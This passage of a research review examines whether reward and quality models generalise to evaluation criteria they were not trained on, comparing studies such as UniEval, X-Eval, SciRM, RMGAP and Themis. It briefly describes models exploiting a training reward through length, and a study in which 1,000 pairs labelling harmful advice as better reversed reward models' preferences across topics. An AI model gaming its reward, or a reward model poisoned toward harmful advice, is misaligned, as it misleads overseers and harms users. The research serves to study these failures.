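When only the language changed, DIAL did as well as training on the target labels. On essays it closed about a seventh of the gap, and two simpler methods did equally well, with correlations of 0.562 and 0.558. The essay setting is the only one of the four where the criterion arguably changed, since judging whether a piece of evidence is effective isn't the same as grading an essay.

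The theory behind DIAL suggests why it might struggle with a new criterion. Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target texts and K limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to a similar one. The proof assumes that the same true reward applies to both datasets. A new criterion breaks that assumption. If researchers keep the texts and change only the criterion, W is zero and the formula promises that the error won't rise, even when the new labels reverse the old ones.

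The evidence that DIAL removes shortcuts comes from a toy task of picking the odd one out of five foods. If four of the five are always fruit in training, the rule "pick whatever isn't a fruit" works perfectly, but it fails when the four are vegetables. A model trained only on the source labels often did no better than guessing on the new kind of example. DIAL used the same labels plus unlabelled examples of the new kind, and learned to pick the odd one out. But Wu and Choudhury admit that the alignment can itself rely on a shortcut. If the source has one vegetable among fruits and the target has one fruit among vegetables, the model can match fruits with vegetables internally and keep a rule that only works on the source.

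### When a shortcut is part of quality

Calling a feature a shortcut implies that raters didn't care about it, but sometimes they do. A longer answer, for example, is often more informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it tells us nothing more about a response's true quality once we know the prompt and all the response's other features. By this definition, length can be spurious in one dataset and relevant in another. Applying the definition requires knowing the true quality, though, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data alone may not distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one.

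Removing a suspected shortcut can also make the model rely on a different one. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot with a penalty on length, its answers got shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases, and none came with the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

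A more serious problem is that the shortcut view explains failures more easily than it predicts them. Any two datasets differ in many features, so after a model fails, researchers can nearly always find one that worked in training but not in the test. A prediction has to name the feature beforehand, as Clymer and colleagues did with their predictability rule. If models use predictability as a shortcut, they should copy the rule's mistakes more often when it worked better on their training data, but the correlation was only 0.2. Models trained on data where the rule was usually wrong should have learned to do the opposite. They showed no sign of this, although some of those datasets were narrow enough to offer other shortcuts.

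HEAP would allow a similar but cleaner prediction, because its informativeness and stance labels cover the same replies. Longer replies to hate speech probably contain more information but don't necessarily take a clearer stance, so a length rule might explain why informativeness transferred and stance didn't. Counting how often the longer reply wins on each criterion would test this before any model is trained.

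The published rank correlation for informativeness in HEAP is near zero, which suggests that the cross-task model's scores could order replies to the same post but not replies to different posts. This counts against a pure length rule. Such a rule ignores the post, so it should order replies about equally well in both cases, unless some posts attract longer replies for unrelated reasons.

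## The view that a model can apply a new criterion once it is stated in words

Agreement, annotation and shortcuts all concern what a model learns from its training labels. A quality model can also receive the criterion as text, alongside the output it scores. Such a criterion-conditioned model can rank the two replies about the senator's home address differently for helpfulness and harmlessness.

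The strongest form of this view is that a capable language model has already learned what the criteria mean from pretraining. It has read many texts in which people call advice actionable or code insecure, and it can usually explain those words. Training only has to teach it to judge by whatever criterion it is given, and that skill should carry over to criteria absent from training, even ones that conflict with the training criteria. On this account, the collapses in HEAP happened because BART-base was too small to use the instruction it received for each criterion.

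If this view is right, changing only the wording of the criterion should change how the model ranks the same two outputs. Most studies that report success on unseen criteria don't test this directly, so their results should be read with some care.

### A yes-or-no question for each criterion

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, turned every criterion into a yes-or-no question. Their model, UniEval, reads a text, its context and a question such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

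score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. To judge a new criterion, the user changes the question and keeps the same model.

Zhong and colleagues built UniEval from T5-large, a general language model. They first trained it on about 185,000 yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether one statement follows from another, and then trained it on specific criteria using artificial examples. For summaries, they used the reference summaries as good examples and damaged them to make bad ones. They shuffled, repeated or deleted a span of words to reduce fluency, for instance, and swapped in a sentence from a similar summary to reduce coherence.

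Zhong and colleagues trained the dialogue version on naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. When they asked it whether responses were understandable, a criterion it had never been trained on, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with human ratings, compared with 0.327 for the best earlier metric. The result was promising, but understandability is close to naturalness and coherence, so agreement between criteria could account for much of it.

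UniEval also transferred to a new kind of text, descriptions of restaurants and hotels generated from structured data. Its correlations there averaged 0.282, compared with 0.255 before it had trained on any quality criterion. Nearly all of that ability therefore came from pretraining and practice at answering questions, as the view would predict, though both averages are low.

Versions of UniEval trained on a single criterion transferred very unevenly. Training on relevance gave a correlation of 0.543 on the coherence of summaries, almost the same as training on coherence itself (0.546), while training on factual consistency gave 0.176. The agreement view explains this at least as well. Zhong and colleagues created incoherent summaries by replacing one sentence and irrelevant ones by replacing several, so the two sets of artificial labels had nearly the same meaning. Also, when every training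 example contains the same question, a model can fit the labels without using the question.

### Judging a related criterion first

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *X-EVAL*, gave the model a definition of each criterion and made deliberate use of the agreement between criteria. They started from Flan-T5-large, a 780-million-parameter version of T5 that had already learned to follow instructions, and trained it in two stages:

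1. The model learns from human ratings on 14 criteria. The ratings come in four formats: giving a score, choosing the better of two texts, ranking three texts and answering a yes-or-no question.
2. The model trains on the same tasks again, but the input now includes the human ratings of the text on other criteria, written out as sentences such as "This sentence is consistent with the source."

To judge a text on a new criterion, X-Eval compares the criterion's definition with the definitions of other criteria and picks the most similar one. It judges the text on that similar criterion first, adds the result to the input, and then judges the text on the new criterion.

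Liu and colleagues tested X-Eval on criteria absent from its training, using FED, a set of rated conversations with chatbots. Six criteria, such as depth and flexibility, apply to whole dialogues, and five, such as specificity, apply to single responses. The table gives average Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Model | Whole dialogues | Single responses |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.007 | 0.215 |
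| Flan-T5-large, no further training | 0.395 | 0.247 |
| Trained on yes-or-no questions without definitions | 0.399 | 0.300 |
| X-Eval, first stage only | 0.445 | 0.342 |
| X-Eval, both stages | 0.485 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4, prompted as a judge | 0.573 | 0.455 |

(Liu and colleagues print 0.030 for UniEval on whole dialogues, but their six individual figures average 0.007.)

UniEval's earlier success did not carry over to a second dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to single responses and so failed on whole dialogues. That explanation can't account for its correlation of only 0.082 on the understandability of single responses, a criterion on which it had reached 0.468 in the earlier dataset. Liu and colleagues may have tested a different version of UniEval, but the drop is large for a criterion with the same name.

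Liu and colleagues made X-Eval by training Flan-T5 as a judge. Before that training, Flan-T5 already had about four-fifths of X-Eval's correlation with human ratings on whole dialogues, which supports the claim that the relevant knowledge comes from pretraining. The training raised the correlation on average, but lowered it on flexibility, from 0.424 to 0.324.

The step of judging a related criterion first contributed little. On four criteria that X-Eval was trained on, leaving the step out lowered the average correlation only from 0.605 to 0.600. Replacing X-Eval's judgement of the related criterion with the human rating raised the correlation to 0.664. Ratings on related criteria therefore do contain useful information, but X-Eval's judgements were too inaccurate to supply much of it.

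### Reasoning over a written rubric

*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) presents SciRM, a more recent model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. SciRM was built from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contains the text to judge, a description of the criterion, the meaning of the scores and some worked examples. The training data cover three criteria for the related-work sections of papers and five for comments in peer reviews. The five include actionability (how clearly a comment tells the authors what to do) and grounding (how specifically it refers to a part of the paper).

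They trained SciRM with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. An answer earns 1.5 points if its score matches the label and 0.5 if the score is wrong but on the right scale. A score off the scale earns 0.25, and an answer with no score loses 0.5. Very short or very long answers also lose points, because in early runs some models exploited the reward and others kept writing until they hit the length limit.

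A second stage produces SciRM-Ref. The model gets back its own reasoning without the score, along with a request to look at the criteria again. It earns 1 point for correcting a wrong score and 0.5 for keeping a right one. It loses 0.5 for staying wrong and 1 for changing a right score to a wrong one.

Knowing the word "actionable" may not be enough to apply the criterion. For example, a reviewer remarks that a paper's test datasets all have short outputs, and that this is "a slightly limited setting for the claims". Under the rubric, 3 out of 5 means that a comment explicitly states an action but is vague about how to carry it out, and 1 means that the authors don't know what to do. The correct score is 1, since the reviewer never asks for anything. SciRM gave the comment a 1, while the original Qwen2.5 model gave it a 3, even though its output acknowledged that the comment lacked explicit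 instructions.

To test the model on new criteria, Şahinuç and colleagues trained another version, SciRM-Masked, without data on actionability or grounding. Accuracy here is the share of comments given exactly the right score, so random guessing among five scores gives 20%.

| Model | Actionability (%) | Grounding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 32 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 66 |
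| o3-mini | 49 | 63 |
| SciRM-Masked | 49–58 | 48–60 |
| SciRM | 62 | 70 |

The ranges for SciRM-Masked come from its rank among the other models. On actionability, for example, it beat o3-mini but fell short of SciRM-Ref, which scored 58%. So without actionability labels, it made between 57% and 87% of the improvement that SciRM made with them. For grounding, the range is 27% to 67%.

That is much better than the collapses in HEAP, but the prompts include worked examples as well as a definition, so the result doesn't show what a model can do with a stated criterion alone. SciRM-Masked was also trained on the helpfulness and verifiability of comments from the same dataset, scored on the same five-point scale. Helpful comments are often actionable, and a model can learn how strictly a dataset is scored without learning anything about actionability. GPT-5.2's 40% suggests that knowing how the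 dataset is scored matters, because GPT-5.2 surely has a concept of actionable advice, but the line between a 2 and a 3 is a convention of the dataset. Some of the errors behind the low scores are probably near misses, since Şahinuç and colleagues found that models confuse adjacent scores on comments where the annotators disagreed.

They also tried two tasks that were entirely absent from training. In the novelty task, the model reads two summaries of opinions about a paper and decides whether their verdicts on its novelty match. In the revision task, the model judges whether an edited paragraph follows an instruction (relatedness) and whether it improves on the original (correctness).

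| Model | Novelty (%) | Revision: relatedness (%) | Revision: correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 71 | 80 | 66 |
| SciRM | 61 | 82 | 73 |
| SciRM-Ref | 74 | 82 | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 58 | 86 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 82 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 78 | 88 | 80 |

The novelty result that Şahinuç and colleagues cite is weak evidence that the second stage strengthens reasoning. The test has only 76 pairs of summaries, and the two summaries reach the same verdict in 56 of them, so always answering "same verdict" would score 73.7%, as good as SciRM-Ref. The standard error is about 5 points, so the test can't distinguish SciRM-Ref from the untrained Qwen2.5 model either.

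The revision task is far more informative because it has 3,092 examples for each criterion. Training raised SciRM's scores by 7 points on correctness and 2 on relatedness, so some of what it learned carried over. But Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size with no training on scientific writing, did better on both. On this new task, choosing a better pretrained model helped more than training an older one to judge. That fits the claim that pretraining supplies the knowledge, but it also suggests that training a model to judge matters less than the view implies.

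### Reading a judgement from the model's internal state

A model can also contain a usable judgement that it fails to express in words. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave Qwen3-1.7B a question, a response and one criterion from a rubric. They then trained a linear probe on the model's internal state at the last token instead of using its written answer. The probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in that state to predict whether GPT-4o would label the response as meeting the criterion. The language model itself doesn't change, so any understanding of the criterion has to come from its earlier training, and the probe only has to find where the model represents "satisfied".

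Each question has its own rubric, so the probe is constantly applied to criteria with new wording. Xie and colleagues also trained it on some subjects and tested it on others. They measured macro-F1, which averages the probe's performance on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. Guessing gives about 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Tested on science | Tested on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Science rubrics | 0.754 | 0.718 |
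| Medical rubrics | 0.702 | 0.782 |

The science probe scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, and the probe trained on those rubrics scored 0.782, so the science probe kept roughly three-quarters of the advantage over guessing.

This is good evidence that whether a response meets a criterion is represented similarly in both subjects. It is less clear whether this shows transfer to a new criterion. The criteria in such rubrics are mostly about whether an answer includes or avoids particular content, so moving from science to medicine is a much smaller change than moving from grammar to offensiveness. Good answers also tend to meet most of their criteria, so a probe that detected good answers could do fairly well while ignoring the criterion. Swapping criteria between items would be one way to check for this.

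The same study suggests that small models may have the necessary knowledge even when their written answers are poor. On a larger set of science rubrics, Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.443 when it answered in words, while the probe reached 0.835. Qwen3-0.6B, which is about four times the size of BART-base, reached 0.793 with a probe. But BART also gave its scores through a linear layer, so poor written answers can't explain the failures in HEAP. BART's weaker pretraining is a more plausible explanation than its size alone.

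### Pairs whose order depends on the criterion

A more direct test needs pairs of answers where the better one depends on the criterion. In 2024, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write thousands of such pairs for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In one, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer that discusses nutrition and history is better under a criterion about nutritional and historical facts, while the answer that discusses the economics of the pizza industry is better under a criterion about economic impact.

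Every pair appears under two opposing criteria, so a model that ignores the stated criterion and relies on earlier criteria or a fixed preference for longer answers gets exactly half of the judgments right. Pitis and colleagues also wrote a version that replaces each criterion with a scenario, such as a student entering a business competition, from which the model must infer what matters. On samples of 100, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

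| Model | No criterion (%) | Stated criterion (%) | Scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM (7B, scalar) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| UltraRM (13B, scalar) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.4 | 85.0 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.6 | 72.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral RM, trained on such pairs | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

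The first two rows show ordinary scalar reward models. They were not designed to take a separate criterion, but when the prompt included one, they usually preferred the answer that met it. This is the best evidence for the view so far, because only the criterion could have indicated which answer to prefer.

The Llama results also suggest that a lack of instruction training explains the early collapses better than model size does. Making the base model almost nine times larger raised accuracy by about 5 points, while training the 8B model to follow instructions raised it by 17. BART-base had no instruction training before HEAP.

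However, these pairs are easy, because Pitis and colleagues designed them so that the right answer would be obvious once the criterion was known. A model could often succeed by matching words, since the essay for the economic criterion is about economics. For a harder test, they took real user preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings, so a model that followed the instruction would disagree with the users most of the time.

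With the instruction, UltraRM's agreement with them fell only slightly, from 77.1% of pairs to 71.9%. Mistral RM's fell from 77.6% to 64.8%, and to 51.8% after training on the pairs with opposing criteria. GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 39.3%. So these models could add a stated preference to their usual standard for a good answer but had trouble overturning that standard. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the view, because a model has to overturn what it learned when a new criterion conflicts with the training criteria. The agreement view predicts a reversal in those same cases.

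### Preferences implied by a situation

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a similar but harder test from 1,097 requests. Each request has four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a new prompt describing a situation in which that response would be best. When the topic is armed robbery, for instance, one prompt describes someone drafting legal documents and another describes someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

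Zhou and Li didn't want a model to succeed by picking the correct answer over a wrong one, so they checked the final answers to mathematics problems, ran code against unit tests and removed refusals to harmless questions. Language models also rated the responses for quality and consistency of meaning, and people inspected a fifth of the items.

As another safeguard, each response is the right choice under its own prompt and the wrong choice under the other three. If a model scores only correctness, or only length, and gives response A a higher score than response B under every prompt, it will be right when A is the right choice and wrong when B is, so its pair accuracy will be 50%.

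Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of reward models and chatbots acting as judges, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The highest pair accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model. When the task was to pick the right response out of four, where guessing gives 25%, the highest accuracy was 49.27%, from the chatbot Qwen3-235B. The Skywork model scored almost the same, 49.16%, although Qwen3-235B is nearly 30 times larger. Stronger chatbots have come out since, so these figures may understate what the best ones can do.

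Several configurations scored below 50%, and one scored 30%, but these aren't reversals. In these configurations, chatbots rated each response separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, so two responses could tie, and Zhou and Li counted ties as errors.

Rewording the prompt also changed the rankings. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each prompt that expressed the same preference. The Skywork model ranked the four responses the same way under all three versions 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B only 16% of the time. A model that had understood the preference should have been much more consistent, although small differences between two unsuitable responses can also change the order.

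These results suggest that existing reward models do not adapt to whatever a user wants. They are weaker evidence against the view that a model can apply a criterion once it is stated, because most of the prompts imply a style without naming it. A model that can tell a casual answer from a formal one when asked may still fail by misjudging what a group of teenagers needs. Pitis and colleagues found that replacing a stated criterion with a scenario lowered accuracy by 12 points for Mistral RM and by 15 for GPT-4 Turbo. A loss of that size would account for much of the gap between the 87% that ordinary reward models reached on stated criteria and the 70% in RMGAP.

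On this view, a model also needs training to judge by the criterion it receives, and the reward models in RMGAP mostly learned from general preferences. Pitis and colleagues used Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from other researchers in which a system prompt describes what the user values, to test the effect of such training. Mistral RM ranked 67.9% of the dataset's pairs correctly before training on pairs with opposing criteria and 78.7% afterwards.

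## Whether varied or closely related training criteria transfer better

Suppose a team wants a reward model to judge code security but has no security labels, so it must choose other criteria to label. If transfer depends on how well the criteria agree, the team should label the few that agree best with security, because labels for any others would make the model's ranking less like a ranking by security. If a model can apply any criterion stated in words, the team should label many different criteria, including conflicting ones, so that the model has to use each description to fit the labels.

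The two views disagree most clearly about the effect of adding unrelated training criteria. If a model learns a single ranking, the average of all its training criteria, and trains on one criterion that correlates at 0.5 with the held-out one, adding a criterion unrelated to both cuts the ranking's correlation with the held-out criterion to 0.5/√2, or 0.35. By the arcsine rule, the model's accuracy falls from 66.7% to 61.5%, or to 58.0% if three such criteria are added. On the stated-criterion view, these additions should do no harm and may help, since they give the model practice at switching between criteria.

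Under the agreement view, a longer list of training criteria can still transfer better than a short one. Suppose four criteria are unrelated to one another but each correlates at 0.3 with the held-out one. A perfect judge of any one of them would score 59.7% on the held-out criterion, while their average would correlate with it at 0.6 and score 70.5%. So finding that variety helps wouldn't by itself refute the agreement view. The HEAP clusters don't settle the question either, because restricting training to similar criteria made little difference for all but two criteria.

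### Five criteria for judging code

The most detailed recent evidence comes from reward models for code. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) collected more than 350,000 pairs of code samples covering five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Over a third of the pairs come from GitHub commits, which are saved changes to a program. If a commit was meant to make a file more secure, the new version counts as better on security. Other pairs come from programming contests or from working code into which a language model inserted bugs.

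Paul and colleagues trained their models on about 110,000 general preference pairs and then on the code pairs. To measure transfer, they trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on the code pairs for a single criterion each and tested every version on all five criteria. The table gives pair accuracy, with training criteria in the rows and test criteria in the columns. The last row is Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model built on the same pretrained model, Qwen3-8B.

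| Trained on | Correctness (%) | Speed (%) | Memory use (%) | Readability (%) | Security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.31 | 58.76 | 70.11 | 62.34 | 75.58 |
| Speed | 74.91 | 82.67 | 66.48 | 60.23 | 69.32 |
| Memory use | 69.97 | 67.79 | 83.74 | 56.31 | 68.72 |
| Readability | 76.56 | 60.19 | 70.61 | 71.11 | 67.71 |
| Security | 78.67 | 60.09 | 73.12 | 58.77 | 87.32 |
| All five | 91.75 | 83.65 | 92.04 | 86.06 | 93.34 |
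| General preferences (Skywork) | 87.25 | 64.63 | 71.63 | 75.05 | 74.97 |

All 20 held-out results are above the 50% expected from guessing. The lowest is 56.31%, for readability after training on memory use. Because the readability test has about 1,500 pairs, this is nearly five standard errors above guessing. On average, the single-criterion models' advantage over guessing was about half of what direct training gave, but the share ranged from 27% to 71%.

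Transfer was strongest between correctness and security, at 78.67% in one direction and 75.58% in the other. It was weakest to readability, where no held-out result exceeded 62.34%. Speed was also hard to learn from other criteria. Training on correctness, readability or security gave about 60% on speed, while training on memory use gave 67.79%. The higher score from memory use fits the agreement view, since faster code often uses memory better, and some of the contest data supplied labels for both. But training on speed gave the lowest held-out score on memory use. That ranking may be due to chance, because the memory test has only 289 pairs and a standard error of almost 3 points.

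Some of the differences between directions are large. Training on speed gave 74.91% accuracy on correctness, but training on correctness gave only 58.76% on speed. Training on readability gave 76.56% on correctness, and the reverse gave 62.34%. Paul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training on correctness transfers better to the other criteria than the reverse, because changes made for other reasons often alter what the code does. In their results, transfer to correctness was more accurate than transfer from it for three of the four other criteria, and for memory use the two directions were level.

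The raw accuracies may not be the right comparison, though. Almost every existing reward model in the study also scored highest on correctness, so those pairs are probably easier for any reward model. One way to allow for this is to divide by the advantage from direct training, and by that measure, transfer from correctness was better only for memory use. Comparing each result with the model's accuracy after the general training alone would be more informative, but the main results don't include that figure.

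The missing baseline also makes it hard to say how much of the transfer came from training on the code criteria. A model that had learned only general preferences might already score 70% on security. The Skywork model's results make this a serious possibility, since it beat 17 of the 20 held-out results without training on these criteria. On readability, it also beat the model trained on readability. Paul and colleagues' single-criterion models outperform most existing reward models on the overall average, but that average includes each model's own criterion. On readability, 12 of the 18 existing models of similar size beat every model that had trained on a different criterion.

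### What joint training added

The model trained on all five criteria was more accurate on each criterion than the model trained on that criterion alone. The gain was 15 points for readability, 8 for memory use, 6 for security and about 1 each for correctness and speed. Paul and colleagues take this as evidence of positive transfer between the criteria. The result is hard to reconcile with the simple averaging model, in which extra criteria should have lowered accuracy on each one.

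Oddly, however, readability gained the most. Models had learned it least well from the other four criteria, which therefore seemed to contain little information about it. Joint training also used far more data, which may explain some of the gain. And in every commit pair, for every criterion, the better file is the one a programmer wrote later. A model could improve on all the pairs by learning what a revised file looks like, for example that it handles more unusual inputs.

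The test sets partly support this suspicion. Commits supply 91% of the test pairs for readability, 87% for memory use and 78% for security, the three criteria that gained most from joint training. They supply less than a fifth of the pairs for correctness and speed, which gained little. With only five criteria, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gain to transfer between criteria.

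Paul and colleagues also tested whether stating the criterion mattered. In their main training run, 65% of the pairs came with a description of one criterion, 20% with a list of all the criteria and 15% with neither. They compared this model with one that never received any description:

| Tested on | Own labels only (%) | All five, no criterion stated (%) | All five, criterion stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
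| Correctness | 90.31 | 90.60 | 91.75 |
| Speed | 82.67 | 80.83 | 83.65 |
| Memory use | 83.74 | 91.00 | 92.04 |
| Readability | 71.11 | 82.05 | 86.06 |
| Security | 87.32 | 91.93 | 93.34 |

Across all test pairs, accuracy was 87.88% without a description of the criterion and 89.78% with the correct one. The main model scored 88.16% when it received the full list of criteria at test time, so nearly all of the benefit came from naming the specific criterion. Adding the other criteria lowered accuracy only on speed, by about 2 points when no criterion was stated, and stating the criterion more than reversed that loss.

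This supports the claim that a description can reduce interference between criteria, but the interference was small to begin with. One reason may be that Paul and colleagues selected commits with a single purpose, so the difference between the two files usually reveals which criterion applies. If one version adds a check on a user's input, for example, a description adds little because the change already shows that the pair is about security. Pairs in which one version is safer and the other faster would be a much harder test.

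Paul and colleagues merged the weights of five models, each trained on a single criterion. The merged model scored 77.07%, over 10 points below joint training without descriptions. They think this happened because the separate models had learned very different scales for their scores, which is plausible because the pairwise loss only weakly constrains the scale.

Even taken at face value, the Themis results don't show how well training on varied criteria transfers to a new one. The experiments compare training on one criterion with training on all five, which leaves no unseen criterion on which to test the model trained on all five. Training on four criteria and testing on the fifth would have measured this transfer.

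### A reversed preference that spread across topics

A narrow training set can have broad effects when the criterion stays the same. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two Skywork reward models that had been trained on 26 million preference pairs and trained them further on 1,000 pairs about a single topic, either medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. They then tested the models on eight topics, including law, sport and careers.

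Before this training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. After training on medical advice, it preferred the harmful answer in an average of 86.0% of pairs on the seven other topics, and after training on financial advice, it did so in 97.3%. The rate varied by topic, and the medically trained model preferred harmful relationship advice only 55% of the time. By the original standard, average accuracy on the held-out topics therefore fell from 100% to 14% and 3%, a far more complete reversal than any in HEAP.

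A control shows that brief training on narrow data wasn't enough to cause this. Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as better. It preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs across the eight topics, so it mostly kept its original preference.

They traced the reversal to two changes in the model's internal state at the last token:

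- **Compression.** The states for sound and harmful answers became much more alike. In the Llama-based model, the angle between them shrank from 27.6° to about 3.5°, and the average gap in score shrank from 37 points to about 3. The politeness training had almost the same effect, reducing the angle to 4°.
- **Rotation.** The score depends on the angle between the state and a fixed direction, with a smaller angle giving a higher score. At first, the average state for sound answers was about 15° closer to that direction than the one for harmful answers. After politeness training, it was still closer by 1.2°. After training on harmful preferences, the harmful answers were closer by 1.1° to 1.4°.

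Compression came first, removing about 70% of the difference between the two angles in the first 10 of the 63 training steps, but at that point the model still preferred sound answers in more than 90% of pairs. With so little separation left, a further rotation of a few degrees was enough to reverse the order. Puri and Prakash don't claim that a reversal requires compression. When they trained an ordinary Llama chatbot on the same pairs with a related method, its preference for the harmful answers rose from 25% to about 70%, while its internal states for the two kinds of answer moved further apart.

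The spread was also limited. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, the medically trained model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs and the financially trained one in 36.9%. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the models lost 11.0 and 6.6 points but still scored above 85%. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models had learned something narrower than a general preference for harm, perhaps a preference for plausible but harmful advice.

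### New topics are an easier test than new criteria

The criterion was the same for every topic, whether the advice was sound, and the further training reversed the models' judgments of it. The 86.0% and 97.3% are therefore not evidence that training on one criterion prepares a model for another. The Skywork models could already separate sound advice from harmful advice across topics, so the 1,000 pairs didn't have to teach them to do this. A new criterion may require a model to separate outputs in a way it hasn't learned.

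*Themis* tested transfer between programming languages and transfer between criteria on the same benchmark. Paul and colleagues trained some models on a single criterion and others on 50,000 pairs in a single programming language. The Python model averaged about 75% on the seven languages it hadn't trained on, and the Java model just under 80%. The single-criterion models averaged 67% on the criteria they hadn't trained on. Accuracy was about 8 to 11 points lower on new languages than on the training language, and about 16 points lower on new criteria than on the training criterion. The comparison is rough because the single-criterion training sets varied in size and the general training contributed to all the results.

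Other comparisons that kept the criterion roughly fixed also found moderate losses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested transfer across datasets, and Xie and colleagues tested how well a probe transferred from science to medical rubrics.

*MASPRM* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It trained a model to score the intermediate steps of several AI agents working together on a problem, then used the scores to guide a search for the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search succeeded 62.5% of the time without a learned reward model. A model trained on GSM8K raised this to 82.9%. One trained on harder mathematics problems raised it to 73.6%, which is 54% of the gain from training on GSM8K itself. In the other three transfers between datasets, the model kept 58% to 59% of the gain.

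These shares are only slightly higher than the average for new criteria in *Themis*. But they count only what the reward model added to the search, while the *Themis* shares count everything above guessing, including any gains from general training, which makes the *Themis* transfers look better than they were. So it is fair to call a new topic "easier" on average, but the loss can still be large.

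### Training on many criteria

Several recent projects have followed the stated-criterion view and trained on a wide range of written criteria. *RewardAnything* (2025) trained a model on 150 criteria, called principles, and tested it on 50 others. It used about 173,000 training pairs, or some 1,150 per principle. *RLBFF* (2025) had far fewer labels per principle, with about 33,000 labels covering 1,414 distinct principles. Showing that variety was responsible for a high score on new principles would require a comparison with a model trained on the same number of pairs but fewer principles.

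Some studies vary the training mixture. *Omni-Reward* (2025) trained a model to apply freely worded criteria to text, images and video. Training on one type of task brought only marginal improvements, while mixing types led to much better results across tasks. *FRABench and UFEval* (2025) similarly found that training on criteria from several visual tasks improved judgements on most criteria. In its example, training on labels for whether captions match images improved judgements on a related criterion, whether generated images contain the right objects, which the agreement view would also predict.

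In both studies, a broader mixture can also mean more data, or data closer to the tests. A model trained only on text has not been trained to score videos, so it may do poorly on them for reasons unrelated to the number of criteria. *Omni-Reward* also found a clear drop in performance when it removed the data that taught the model to follow instructions and kept only general preferences. This suggests that training a model to use the stated criterion matters, whatever the number of criteria.

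The evidence for training on a single overall preference instead is not very favourable. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges of text and images on criteria that often conflict. For one model, this training raised the score on reasoning tasks from 40.7 to 43.2 but lowered it on open-ended tasks from 48.8 to 47.3. *Multi-Crit* concludes that judges trained this way fail to generalise to varied criteria, and recommends training on individual criteria. That is reasonable, but the results don't show whether those criteria should be similar or different.

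*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) separates the written criteria from training. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs of images with 75.9% accuracy without a rubric and 77.5% to 79.2% with one, depending on which model wrote the rubric. Using better criteria for judging can therefore help a little without further training, but this result doesn't show which criteria to train on.

The language experiment in *Themis* is the best-controlled comparison of narrow and varied training in these studies because every model received 50,000 pairs, though it varied only the programming language, not the criterion. The model trained on all eight languages averaged 85.31%, compared with 81.42% for Java alone and 78.62% for Python alone. It scored less than a point below the Java model on Java and the Python model on Python. Much of its advantage on other languages is unsurprising, since it had trained on every language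 in the test. A model trained on only the most common languages did almost as well, at 84.87%, which is better evidence that variety helps with unfamiliar languages.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made the equivalent comparison for criteria, though the Themis data would allow one. Researchers could hold out security and train one model on 50,000 correctness pairs and another on 50,000 pairs spread over the other four criteria, all taken from commits. Correctness was the best single source for security, at 75.58%, so the agreement view predicts that the first model would score higher on security unless the remaining criteria add information that correctness lacks. If the second model scored higher only when the prompt stated the criterion, that would favour the stated-criterion view.

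## Which tests separate the explanations

Low accuracy on a held-out criterion does not by itself show its cause. Researchers can test the explanations by keeping the trained model fixed and changing one thing, such as the labels, the choice of test pairs or the wording of the criterion, because the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Test | Result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
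| Transfer follows agreement between criteria | Label the same pairs on both criteria | The model is mostly right where the labels agree and mostly wrong where they conflict |
| The annotation differs | Relabel a sample of the held-out criterion under the training protocol | Accuracy recovers with the same model and texts |
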